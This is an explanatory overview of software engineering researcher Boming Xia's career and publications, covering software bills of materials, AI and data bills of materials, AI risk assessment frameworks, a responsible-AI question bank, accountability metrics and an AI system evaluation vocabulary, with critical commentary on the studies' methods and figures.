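# Boming Xia's research career in software engineering and responsible AI

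## Career and institutions

Boming Xia is a software engineering researcher who works on the safety of AI systems. He is a postdoctoral research fellow at the Responsible AI Research (RAIR) Centre in Adelaide, a partnership between Adelaide University, the South Australian Government and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. He did his doctoral research at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and at Data61, which was CSIRO's data and digital arm until 2026.

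On his Adelaide University staff page (*Mr Boming Xia*), Xia describes his field as "responsible and safe AI from a software engineering perspective" and adds an interest in connecting system-level practices with machine learning. In keeping with that description, he and his coauthors mostly study the inventory of a model's parts, the checks before and after its release, and the controls on what it may do, rather than how it is trained. Xia, Bi and colleagues (2023) studied inventories of ordinary software in *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials*. A framework for evaluating AI systems followed in 2024, and the latest papers deal with AI agents.

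### Basic terms

A software supply chain consists of the components, tools, suppliers and steps used to build and deliver software. Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers did not write, so a flaw in one popular library ends up in every product that includes it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a product's components and their dependencies. *On the Way to SBOMs* (Bi, Xia and colleagues, 2023) links interest in SBOMs to a rise in supply chain attacks. People usually compare an SBOM to the list of ingredients on a food packet, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre does in *New guidance on integrating a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, because anyone with the list can check whether the product contains an ingredient found to be bad. The idea has since spread beyond software, and *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials*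 (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) also covers hardware, datasets, learning models and cryptographic products.

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI so that it benefits people and society while limiting harm. The RAIR Centre acknowledges in Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* that there is no fixed, universally agreed set of responsible AI principles.

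An AI model is a trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the complete software product, which combines one or more models with conventional software. In a bank's customer assistant, for example, a language model writes the replies, while conventional software handles logins, stores account data, filters outgoing messages and logs past conversations. A well-behaved model can still disclose another customer's balance if the database returns the wrong record, and the filter can stop a bad answer from the model. Testing the model alone would miss both cases, so the difference matters a lot to software engineers.

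A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many tasks. Large language models are the most familiar example. An AI agent is a system in which a foundation model plans and uses tools to reach a goal. It might read files, run commands or send messages, so a mistake changes something in the world, not just the text on a screen.

### Positions

Xia's earliest documented position is as a PhD student at the University of New South Wales, listed on CSIRO's undated page *Our Students*. He registered on the conference site Researchr on 13 January 2023, and his profile there gives his affiliation as "CSIRO's Data61 & University of New South Wales". His papers from 2023 and 2024 list the same two institutions.

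He seems to have published on other subjects before that. A computer science author index lists at least 22 papers under his name from 2020 to 2025. The earliest two are a 2020 conference paper on AI in games and a 2021 article on blockchain-based access control for connected devices. The total overstates his output somewhat, because the index counts a preprint and its published version separately.

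Xia had moved to Adelaide by 15 May 2025, when the University of Adelaide last updated his staff directory entry, *Mr Boming Xia*. The entry lists him as a postdoctoral research fellow in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML). It gives no starting date, so he could have moved at any time after his last papers with a Sydney affiliation. His Researchr profile still showed Data61 and UNSW on 16 May, but such profiles lag behind job changes. The University of Adelaide has since merged with the University of South Australia to form Adelaide University, which explains the change of name in his later affiliations.

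*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) lists Xia's affiliations as the RAIR Centre, Adelaide University and CSIRO, so his move to Adelaide did not end his tie to CSIRO. As of November 2026, his grade at the university is Grant-Funded Researcher (B) in the School of Computer Science and Information Technology. Level B is the second of five levels on the Australian academic scale, where E is a full professor.

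The status of Xia's doctorate is unclear. Adelaide University calls him "Dr" on its RAIR staff page, *Team*, but "Mr" on his own profile as of November 2026. Neither page gives a thesis title, award date or supervisor.

### Data61 and the main collaborators

Liming Zhu coauthored all ten works on Xia's Adelaide profile, Qinghua Lu at least nine and Zhenchang Xing at least seven. Xia is first author of six of the ten. Zhu, Lu and Xing also coauthored the 2023 SBOM study. Because Xia publishes so often with them, his own positions are hard to separate from the group's.

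Zhu is the most senior of them. According to CSIRO's *Dr Liming Zhu*, he is a research director at the agency, headed Data61 in 2025 and 2026, and sits on the RAIR Centre's leadership team. He also represents Australia on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science. He is a conjoint professor at UNSW and, according to his profile there, teaches software architecture and supervises PhD students. These roles link him to both of Xia's Sydney institutions, though they do not show that he supervised Xia's thesis. In May 2023 he gave a keynote, "Software Engineering as the Linchpin of Responsible AI", at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Melbourne, where Xia's SBOM study also appeared.

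Lu leads CSIRO's Software Systems Research Group. She is the only Australian among the 40 experts on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to CSIRO's *Dr Qinghua Lu*, and heads the panel's working group on security, systems and environmental implications. She previously ran Data61's software engineering for AI (SE4AI) team. Xing was that team's science leader as of January 2026, according to CSIRO. His research began with knowledge graphs and analysing how programmers behave, and has more recently turned to tools for responsible AI. He also leads a project on bills of materials for data.

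The SE4AI team works on a problem that older software engineering did not have. An engineer who finds a fault in a conventional program can usually trace it to a line of code that somebody wrote, but the faults in a trained model's behaviour can't be traced this way. The team therefore puts more of the engineering effort into the rest of the system and the process of building it. Its members have published collections of reusable design solutions, general templates for systems that contain foundation models, and question lists for assessing risk. Xia's papers take the same forms, so their emphasis on catalogues and frameworks reflects the team's style as much as Xia's own.

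The contribution statement in *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) is a rare record of who did what. It lists Xia for the concept (shared with Zhu, Xing and Lu), the method and the original draft, and lists Zhu, Xing, Lu and the statistician Dino Sejdinovic for supervision. The statement covers only this paper and does not establish anyone's role during Xia's doctorate.

Data61 no longer exists as a separate unit. It grew out of National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre founded in 2002. In May 2014 the federal government announced that it would stop funding NICTA after June 2016, and the centre then merged with CSIRO's digital research unit. *CSIRO pulls the plug on Data61 with manufacturing amalgamation* (2026), by the CSIRO Staff Association, the staff union, describes both Data61's formation and its end. In March 2024 managers warned Data61 staff of a funding shortfall that could cut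 operations by up to 20 per cent. By the union's count, about 120 people had left by November 2025, and the largest group was 28 early-career researchers. A CSIRO spokesperson declined to confirm the total to the news outlet InnovationAus.

CSIRO (2026) announced in May that it was combining Data61 with its manufacturing researchers in a new unit, CSIRO Technology, and would gradually phase out the Data61 name. This is probably why Xia's June 2026 paper lists "CSIRO" where earlier ones list "CSIRO's Data61". The software engineering work has continued. Lu still leads a group, and Adelaide University listed SE4AI among CSIRO's strengths when it advertised for a new RAIR director in late 2026.

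Xia was also web and publicity chair of the 2024 workshop on Responsible AI Engineering (RAIE), and he worked on its publicity and web presence again in 2025. That year he was also publicity and social media co-chair of CAIN, the International Conference on AI Engineering, where he had published in 2023 and 2024. Doctoral students and new postdocs commonly fill these junior posts, which involve promoting a meeting more than choosing its papers. Both meetings have ties to Lu, who chairs RAIE's steering committee and was CAIN's program chair in 2025.

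### The RAIR Centre

The centre opened on 9 December 2024 at Lot Fourteen, an innovation district in central Adelaide. CSIRO (2024) described it as a joint effort of Data61 and AIML, with the state government as partner. The partners pledged A$20 million, with A$10 million from the University of Adelaide and A$5 million each from CSIRO and the South Australian Government, according to InDaily's *Australian research centre launched to tackle responsible AI* (2024).

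The partnership is meant to give each side expertise it lacks. AIML has more than two hundred members and works on machine learning, particularly computer vision and language, while CSIRO brings software engineers. Xia, who came from the software engineering side, has stated an interest in joining system-level practice to machine learning, which is close to the centre's own plan.

The centre has four research themes. Two of them have changed names since the launch.

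| Theme at launch | Current name | Aim | Co-leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tackling misinformation | Unchanged | Trace where AI-generated content comes from and detect fakes | Simon Lucey, Surya Nepal |
| Safe AI in the real world | Unchanged | Let AI perceive, move and act safely in physical surroundings | Qi Wu, Jiajun Liu |
| Diverse AI | AI system evaluation for safety | Build AI that recognises the limits of its knowledge and expresses uncertainty reliably | Dino Sejdinovic, Qinghua Lu |
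| AI that can explain its actions | Causal AI for a changing world | Build AI that reasons about cause and effect, beyond correlation | Javen Qinfeng Shi, Lina Yao |

The third theme has a new name but much the same content. In 2024 the partners already wanted systems that could assess the limits of their own knowledge and report uncertainty. Adelaide University's description of the renamed theme adds that such a system should request more data or human help when it lacks enough information. This self-assessment is narrower than evaluation as Xia and his coauthors use the word, which covers any assessment of a system against criteria. A model that reports its confidence accurately would help an evaluator, but someone would still have to test the product built around it.

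The two co-leads come from either side of that gap. Sejdinovic, a professor at AIML, works between statistics and machine learning, on kernel methods (a family of techniques for finding patterns without assuming a fixed formula) and on making learning methods robust. Lu comes from software architecture. Sejdinovic coauthored two 2026 works about agents listed on Xia's profile. He is the clearest example of a new collaborator Xia has gained at Adelaide, and Xia has kept his earlier collaborators.

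The centre's leadership may be about to change. Shi, who works on causal AI, was its director as of January 2026. Later that year, Adelaide University advertised for a director who would also hold a chair in machine learning, with applications closing on 9 November. Perrett Laver's recruitment notice, *Director, Responsible AI Research Centre (RAIR)*, describes the combined post as newly created, with a two-year term.

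The centre's staff page lists Xia among the research fellows, with no theme beside his name. According to Adelaide University, his current research there covers the safety and performance of agents built on foundation models, across their whole lifecycle. The university describes his method as continuous "evaluation-driven development", which uses the results of testing and monitoring to inform an agent's design.

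## Software bills of materials, 2022 to 2024

In late 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management product from the US company SolarWinds. Government agencies and businesses installed the update, which gave the attackers access to their systems. In May 2021, the White House issued Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity, which told companies selling software to the US government to provide software bills of materials (SBOMs).

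An SBOM would probably not have caught the SolarWinds attack, because the attackers tampered with the vendor's build and added no new component to list. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021, is a better argument for SBOMs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the flaw was in a hidden dependency of more than 10 million software projects. Companies had to find out which of their products contained Log4j before they could fix them.

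### What an SBOM records

In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set seven baseline data fields for a software bill of materials (SBOM): each component's supplier, name, version, unique identifier and dependency relationships, plus the SBOM's author and creation time.

Most SBOMs use one of two formats. SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, dates from 2011 and began as a way to track open-source licences. OWASP, a software security foundation, introduced CycloneDX in 2018, and it focuses on vulnerabilities. Both formats record components, versions, licences and dependencies, and differ mostly in details. For example, SPDX can describe a snippet of code within a file, while CycloneDX has a field for how complete a list is (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders*, 2024).

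Suppose researchers find a flaw in versions 2.0 to 2.4 of a library that reads image files. A company sells three products and has an SBOM for each. It uses software to search the SBOMs for the library's identifier and compare the listed version numbers with the affected range.

| Product | Relevant entry in its SBOM | Contains the flaw? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web shop | Image library 2.3 | Yes |
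| Invoicing program | Report generator, which depends on image library 2.1 | Yes |
| Phone app | Image library 2.5 | No |

The search takes seconds, but it only finds the invoicing program if the SBOM lists indirect dependencies. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could use the flaw. The invoicing program may never open an image from outside the company, for example. An engineer has to check, and the company can then publish the answer in a companion document called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX).

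### The ICSE 2023 study

In 2022, Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners from 13 organisations in seven countries to learn how they were using SBOMs. The interviewees had worked in software for about 14 years on average, but with SBOMs for only 1.4. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and sorted the results into themes, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The team used these themes to draw up 26 statements about SBOM practice, tools and concerns.

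They then tested the statements in an online survey. They emailed more than 2,000 developers on GitHub, asked company contacts to pass on the invitation, and advertised on social media. They received 129 responses and removed 27 from people unfamiliar with SBOMs, along with incomplete responses and those finished in under two minutes. This left 65 valid responses from 15 countries.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Disagreed |
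| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency is the biggest benefit of SBOMs | 90.8% | 1.5% |
| Organisations do not generate SBOMs for all their software | 87.7% | 7.7% |
| The benefits of SBOMs outweigh the costs | 86.2% | 7.7% |
| Third-party components come without SBOMs | 83.1% | 13.8% |
| SBOMs for proprietary software need access control | 76.9% | 13.8% |
| There are very few tools for using SBOMs | 75.4% | 12.3% |
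| Users cannot validate the SBOMs that existing tools generate | 69.2% | 18.5% |
| Attackers can exploit the information in SBOMs | 63.1% | 20.0% |
| Vendors should be able to share partial SBOMs | 60.0% | 24.6% |
| AI software needs a different SBOM | 47.7% | 24.6% |
| Organisations generate SBOMs only for internal use | 40.0% | 38.5% |

Practitioners liked SBOMs in principle but often didn't have them, and had little software to read the ones they had. One interviewee imagined a buyer receiving an SBOM and asking, "what do I do with the SBOMs?" Another described a release engineer who might alter an SBOM at the last minute because the customer would otherwise reject the product.

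This is less encouraging than the Linux Foundation's January 2022 finding that 90 per cent of 412 organisations had started or were planning work on SBOMs. Both results could be right, since an organisation that makes an SBOM for only one product would count as having started.

The paper ends with a goal model, a diagram of what would have to improve before more organisations adopted SBOMs. Its three goals are better SBOMs, clearer reasons to use them, and fewer barriers to sharing them. Better SBOMs would need more mature tools, agreed data fields and protection against tampering. Sharing would need ways for a vendor to reveal only part of an SBOM. The model also contains a loop in which wider adoption makes useful tools worth building, and those tools encourage more adoption. The model organises the interview findings well, but the study didn't test whether meeting any of the goals would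 increase adoption.

The study's main weakness is its sample of 65 people, which was small and not random. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way on a result near 50 per cent. People who work on SBOM projects and choose to answer a survey about them probably think well of SBOMs, so the 86.2 per cent who said that the benefits outweigh the costs may not be typical. Their complaints about missing SBOMs and poor tools are more convincing, because they had less reason to exaggerate them. However, most of the survey's statements describe a problem, and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, so the results may still overstate these complaints.

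The mean scores are less reliable than the percentages. The researchers scored strong disagreement as 1, strong agreement as 5 and "not sure" as 0, so an unsure respondent lowers the mean more than one who strongly disagrees. If eight people agree and two are unsure, the mean is 3.2, although everyone with an opinion agreed. For the statement that existing tools should be able to use SBOMs, the paper reports 41.5 per cent agreement, 12.3 per cent disagreement and a mean of 4.03. With those percentages, the mean could be at most 3.71, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

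### Developers' discussions and a second survey

Bi and colleagues, from the same group, then collected 4,786 discussions about SBOMs that developers wrote while working on 510 GitHub projects. They chose projects tagged "SBOM" with more than 10 developers and more than 200 issues, which are the site's public threads for bugs and requests. They sorted the discussions by hand into four phases: planning (41.2 per cent), construction (31.1), delivery (18.2) and maintenance (9.5).

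Overall, 65.3 per cent of the issues remained unresolved. Developers had settled 62 per cent of the discussions on construction, but about 75 per cent of those on delivery were still open, which fits the survey's finding that sharing is hard. The practical problems included one project where generating three SBOMs added half an hour to each build, which then failed because the machine ran out of disk space.

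Bi and colleagues also list 33 possible solutions, such as generating an SBOM automatically with every build and making someone responsible for it. Developers discussed these suggestions, but the study didn't measure whether they worked.

The paper's figures on how long problems take to fix are not usable. It gives the average as about 25 days in one place and 20.3 in another, and both leave out the open issues, which are the majority. For problems with SBOM quality, it reports a mean of 9.1 days and a median of 38.6. These cannot both be correct, because if half of the issues took at least 38.6 days, the mean must be at least 19.3.

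Stalnaker and colleagues, none of them from Xia's group, reached similar conclusions about SBOMs in general. They surveyed 138 practitioners, who gave 150 valid responses to five questionnaires, and interviewed eight of them. The questionnaires were for SBOM users, contributors to critical open-source projects, machine learning developers, engineers of systems that combine hardware and software, and legal practitioners. Only six of these engineers and one legal practitioner replied.

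Like Xia and colleagues, they found low adoption, weak tools and no agreed way to distribute SBOMs. They also found that a third of the SBOM users in their largest group complained of poor SBOMs, as did 12 per cent of the people who made them. Both teams recruited heavily through GitHub, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent samples.

In Xia's survey, 63.1 per cent thought that attackers could exploit an SBOM, but Stalnaker and colleagues call the fear that SBOMs give attackers a road map a misconception, and their interviewees rejected the idea of security through secrecy. Some interviewees in the ICSE study also argued that skilled attackers already have tools for finding out what a program contains. A vendor that worries about disclosure will hesitate to share its SBOMs, whether or not the worry is justified.

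### Sharing part of an SBOM

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Software Supply Chains*, proposed a system for these reluctant vendors. Xia and colleagues presented it at a workshop in Lisbon in April 2024. It relies on verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting the signer. A blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter afterwards, stores the credentials. Only approved members can join the network. The process runs as follows:

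1. An oversight authority, such as a government agency or certification body, checks a vendor's security practices and issues it an eligibility credential.
2. The vendor generates an SBOM and keeps it in its own storage. It then issues an SBOM credential, which contains a link to the SBOM or a fingerprint of it, along with the eligibility credential. The list of components stays off the blockchain.
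3. The vendor decides how much to reveal. It can share the whole SBOM, share selected entries, or only answer a question such as whether the product contains a certain vulnerable component. For this last option, the design uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a claim without revealing the data behind it.
4. The buyer checks the signatures on both credentials and confirms that neither is on a list of revoked credentials. It also checks that whatever the vendor revealed matches the SBOM credential.
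5. If the authority confirms that a vendor falsified an SBOM, it can impose a penalty or revoke the vendor's eligibility.

A vendor that buys components can pass on its suppliers' credentials with its own, so each buyer only has to check its direct supplier.

The prototype uses a Merkle tree to reveal selected SBOM entries. The vendor computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To reveal an entry, the vendor sends it with the few other hashes needed to recompute the final hash. If the result matches, the buyer knows the entry belongs to the original SBOM and learns nothing about the others.

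Xia and colleagues tested the prototype on a simulated blockchain, where it handled 37 to 40 transactions per second and took 13.65 seconds on average to confirm one. The confirmation time mostly reflects the researchers' choice to have the simulated network add a block only every 12 seconds. No real vendors or buyers took part, and the tests didn't cover zero-knowledge proofs. The paper compares the design with existing sharing tools only by their features, so it doesn't show that a blockchain works better than an ordinary signed database. That comparison matters because the system already depends on a central authority.

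The blockchain system also cannot guarantee that an SBOM is accurate. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) identifies the same limit in two existing signing tools, in-toto and cosign, which can show that nobody has altered an SBOM but not that it lists the right components. Under the blockchain design, if the vendor's software missed a vulnerable library, the vendor could still produce a valid proof that the library is absent from the SBOM, even though the product contains it. The eligibility credential covers the vendor's general practices, and penalties help only after somebody notices an error. Selective sharing makes errors harder to notice because buyers see less of the list.

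### Bills of materials for AI and data

The ICSE study also proposed an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). An AI system depends on data, models and configurations as well as code, and these change together. If a bank retrains a fraud detector on new transactions, it gets a new model and may change the settings too. To investigate a bad decision later, the bank needs to know which versions belonged together at the time. Xia and colleagues call a record of these combinations a co-versioning registry.

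They suggest that the registry could sit outside the AIBOM. When a product changes, people normally generate a new SBOM with a new timestamp rather than edit the old one. If the bank retrained its model every night and kept the registry inside the AIBOM, it would need a new AIBOM every day, even when the list of software components hadn't changed. With a separate registry, the AIBOM can stay fairly stable, but a recipient also needs access to the registry and has to trust that it is complete.

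The survey provides little evidence for or against this design. Fewer than half of the respondents agreed that AI software needs a different SBOM, and the question didn't mention registries. One interviewee thought that an AIBOM would only add some AI packages to the usual list. Stalnaker and colleagues found that none of the machine learning developers they surveyed knew of a bill of materials format for AI systems or datasets. Nine of the 20 developers wanted separate documents for models and data, five wanted complementary documents and two wanted a single document.

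The blockchain paper proposes extending the AIBOM to include limits on use, such as a ban on military applications, and a list of known risks. For models that keep learning after release, a series of AIBOMs on the blockchain would record each change. The abstract presents "AIBOM" as a new term, but the ICSE paper had already used it, and Stalnaker and colleagues trace the concept to a 2017 proposal by Chan.

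*Blockchain-Enabled Accountability in Data Supply Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), with Xia as third author, describes a data bill of materials (DataBOM) that records a dataset's origin, versions and licence, what people did to it, and who was responsible. The data stays with its owner. Barclay and colleagues introduced the concept in 2019, and the 2024 paper adds the blockchain and the software architecture.

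The paper's case study follows a dataset through a research institute. A data scientist buys the dataset and creates a record for it. A researcher cleans the data, selects part of it for a paper and records the new version. Later an outside reader notices that missing values appear as zeros. The institute can use the recorded history to look for the step that caused the error, warn the original supplier and publish a corrected version.

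The prototype could look up about 27 records per second but create only about one. Liu and colleagues explain that creation is slow because a record with a full licence and history takes up a lot of space in a block of fixed size. This speed is probably enough for a research institute, but not for a company that changes thousands of files at a time. As with SBOMs, the record depends on what people enter, and if a researcher forgets to log a cleaning step, the blockchain can't reveal the gap. The team planned to combine the DataBOM with an SBOM to make a working AIBOM.

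### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Governments have since addressed some of the problems that practitioners described in 2022. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including Australia's, replaced the NTIA baseline with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The new baseline adds the author's digital signature, the tool that generated the SBOM, and the stage of development when it was generated. It also includes each component's licence and hash. A signature helps protect the SBOM from tampering after it leaves its author. But the accuracy problem remains because the guidance has no test for missing components, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*.

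The new baseline creates no legal duty. TechInformed reports that a January 2026 memo from the White House budget office lets US agencies write contracts that require an SBOM on request, but doesn't make them do so. That is weaker than the mandate practitioners expected after the 2021 order. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

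AIBOMs have moved from proposals to standard formats and official guidelines. CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023, and SPDX followed in 2024. CISA also said in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a joint outline in June 2025, described in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They published a detailed list of AIBOM contents in May 2026.

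The list from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has seven groups of entries. One describes the AIBOM itself, and the others cover the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries for each model include its producer, version, licence, training properties and a hash of files such as the trained weights. The agencies treat the list as an addition to the ordinary SBOM, which still applies to AI systems. This position falls between the two camps in Xia's survey. Some entries can link to outside documentation, which is similar to the separate registries that Xia and colleagues suggested.

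The G7 list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (see its 2026 notice, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*). The list also leaves out implementation details, so companies still have to decide how to keep an AIBOM up to date for a model they retrain every night.

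## AI risk, accountability and system evaluation, 2023 to 2024

A bank can learn from an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) which model it is using and which data went into it, but someone has to assess the system to find out whether the model will treat customers fairly. By 2022 governments, companies and non-profit organisations had published a range of frameworks for such assessments, and Xia and his coauthors began by comparing them.

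### The review of risk frameworks

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16 frameworks for assessing AI risks. The team searched five academic databases and Google in November 2022, and kept only publicly available frameworks with fairly specific instructions. They left out academic papers because they wanted frameworks that organisations were using. One researcher scored each candidate framework as concrete (1), relatively concrete (0.5) or not concrete (0), and two others reviewed the scores.

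Nine of the 16 came from government bodies. They include the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Microsoft, the engineering association IEEE and the World Economic Forum published others.

Xia and colleagues call a framework concrete if its users know what information to supply, which steps to follow, what they will get at the end, and what staff and resources they need. How concrete a framework is depends on the reader. A manager may find "check the system for bias" specific enough, while a developer needs to know which groups of people to compare and how. Xia and colleagues also criticize "trivialized concreteness", where a framework looks specific but offers no solutions. For example, it might list several sources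 of bias without suggesting how to address them.

A framework is connected if its general requirements are supported by specific techniques at the level below, and if its later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, a team whose system holds no personal data shouldn't have to answer questions about storing it. Only ALTAI, an online tool, adjusted its questions in this way.

The review found plenty of gaps:

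| Feature | Frameworks with it, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| States which responsible AI principles it covers | 11 |
| Covers contestability (people's ability to challenge an AI decision) | 5 |
| Clearly specifies ways to reduce risks | 5 |
| Considers risks that remain after a fix, or that the fix creates | 2 |
| Sorts its assessment by stage of the development lifecycle | 1 |
| Names the people involved in each step | 1 |
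| Details the resources needed for each step | 0 |

Fixing one AI risk can create another, which is easy to overlook. For example, a filter that blocks abusive messages to a bank's customer assistant might also block customers who swear because someone has just emptied their account. The two frameworks that considered such risks did so only briefly, with questions like "Are there any residual risks?"

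Thirteen of the frameworks relied on questionnaires or checklists. Xia and colleagues worried that the results would depend too much on the assessors' own beliefs and experience, and called for more objective tools.

The study usefully describes what the frameworks contained, but it doesn't show how well they worked. The researchers read the documents but didn't observe anyone using them, so they couldn't tell whether a missing feature led to worse assessments. They ran their search in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the frameworks mostly predate the widespread use of generative AI. The NIST framework was still a draft at the time.

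### The Responsible AI Question Bank

The same group then built *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023, with Xia as third author), a collection of questions meant to fill some of these gaps. They took 382 questions from five frameworks: ALTAI, the Canadian tool, the NIST framework, Microsoft's impact assessment guide and the New South Wales government's AI assurance framework. They refined these into 293 and recorded the source of each.

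The questions fall under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, which cover wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. Lee and colleagues divided the principles into 31 categories and 68 subcategories. They also gave every question one of three levels, so that executives don't have to answer questions about model selection. Here is one path under transparency and explainability:

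| Level | Intended for | Question (paraphrased) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Executives | Can all users understand the outcome? |
| 2 | Managers | Did the team design the system to be interpretable from the start? |
| 3 | Developers | Did the team look for the simplest and most interpretable model possible? |

An assessor chooses which principles to examine, then asks the top-level question in each category. Depending on the scope of the assessment, the assessor either asks the more detailed questions or moves on to the next category. This saves time, but it makes the assessment depend heavily on the top-level answers. If an executive wrongly believes that users understand the system, the assessor may never ask the developer who knows that they don't.

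Lee and colleagues tried the questions on eight AI projects at a national research organisation in January and February 2023. For each project, an assessor interviewed one to four people for about 90 minutes, with one or two observers present. The projects were at an early stage, and one used AI for drug discovery. The assessors found high privacy, reliability and transparency risks in some projects, and low contestability risks in most.

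The finding on contestability is weak. The published bank has only four questions on that principle, compared with 71 on wellbeing, so the assessors probably had few chances to find a problem. The number of questions on a theme mostly reflects what the writers of five frameworks chose to ask, though Lee and colleagues treat a large number as a sign of more potential risks. The trial shows that assessors can use the questions to find risks, but because it included no comparison with another method, it does not show that they find more than they would with ALTAI alone.

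Participants said some questions didn't suit their project's stage and asked for a way to select questions by stage. The 2023 review had criticised other frameworks for the same gap.

Later versions address this complaint. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) reworked the collection in *Responsible AI Question Bank* and connected it to new regulation such as the EU AI Act. CSIRO's *Question Bank for Safe and Responsible AI Risk Assessment* links to an interactive version, where users can filter the questions by lifecycle phase, risk category or evaluation method.

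Two journal versions followed. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *IEEE Software* and kept the original approach of refining questions from five frameworks. The second version came out in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026, according to Adelaide University. There, Lee and coauthors tag the questions by role and lifecycle stage and describe the set as "evidence-oriented". That could make the answers less subjective, provided assessors ask to see test results or documents rather than simply accepting a yes.

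Lee and colleagues also describe the ESG-AI framework, which adds responsible AI to investors' environmental, social and governance (ESG) assessments of companies.

### Metrics for accountability

The first version of the question bank also had no concrete metrics for measuring the risks it identified, as Lee and colleagues found when discussing its use in a prototype chatbot for risk assessment. In late 2023, Xia led a separate attempt to provide metrics for one of the eight principles, accountability.

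In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023), Xia, Lu and colleagues reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 other documents, such as government guidance and company policies. They divided accountability into three parts. Responsibility means establishing who answers to whom. Auditability means having the evidence to check what those people did. Redressability means having a way to put things right or compensate people after something goes wrong.

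The catalogue has process metrics for what an organisation does, resource metrics for the laws, guidelines and tools it uses, and product metrics for the resulting documents or system features. The review produced 11 process metrics: five for responsibility, four for auditability and two for redressability. The table gives one set of examples for each part.

| Part of accountability | Process metric | Resource metric | Product metric |
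| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Responsible AI training | Standards and guidelines, such as NIST's framework | Training certificates |
| Auditability | Data provenance (recording where data came from and how it changed) | Documentation tools, such as datasheets for datasets | Provenance records |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response | Incident management tools | Records of incidents and responses |

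A company's recruitment software might, for example, reject a qualified applicant. For incident reporting, the catalogue calls for a visible way to complain, a procedure for investigating the complaint and judging its seriousness, and a way to feed the result back into the software's development. The incident tools help staff track the case. The records should show who did what and when, so that an auditor can check whether the company followed its own procedure.

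Xia and colleagues think generative AI makes accountability harder because more organisations are involved in each system. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it and a third may sell access to the result. If the system gives harmful advice, each can blame another or the model itself. Clear roles and records would help settle such disputes, although Xia and colleagues distinguish accountability from liability, which is the legal responsibility for damage.

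The catalogue calls its entries metrics, but most are yes-or-no checks, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. A company that answers every complaint within a day gets the same "yes" as one that has a complaints form but rarely reads the submissions. The paper lists considerations for judging quality but has no scoring system that would distinguish the two companies.

Redressability is the least developed part. Its other process metric is built-in redundancy, such as the two AI chips in Tesla's Autopilot system that must agree on a decision. Redundancy can prevent an accident but does little for someone who has already had one. Neither redressability metric requires an organisation to compensate anybody, although the paper includes compensation in its definition of redressability.

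Xia and colleagues were still testing the metrics with users when they released the paper, so it doesn't show that organisations with more "yes" answers are more accountable in practice. They presented the catalogue at the 2024 CAIN conference in Lisbon. Xia was also second author of another paper at the conference, *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, which looks at the two problems from a lifecycle perspective.

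### A shared vocabulary for evaluation

By 2024 Xia's group had questions for assessing AI systems and metrics for holding their makers accountable. In *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024), Xia, Lu, Zhu and Xing tried to show how such assessments fit with the tests AI developers already run.

Part of the problem is that different professions use the same words differently. To a machine learning researcher, "validation" usually means checking a newly trained model on a set of data kept aside for the purpose. To a software engineer, it means checking that a product does what its users need. People who work in governance are more concerned with assessing the effects on society. The framework therefore gives each term one meaning, and makes "evaluation" the general term for all of them. Here are the main terms, applied to a bank's customer assistant:

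| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Running a model or system to see whether it behaves as expected | Ask for another customer's balance and see whether the assistant refuses |
| Benchmarking | Comparing performance on set standards or tasks | Give several language models the same banking questions |
| Verification | Confirming that the system meets its specified requirements | Check that it logs every conversation, as the specification demands |
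| Validation | Confirming that it meets its users' needs | Find out whether customers can solve their problems with it |
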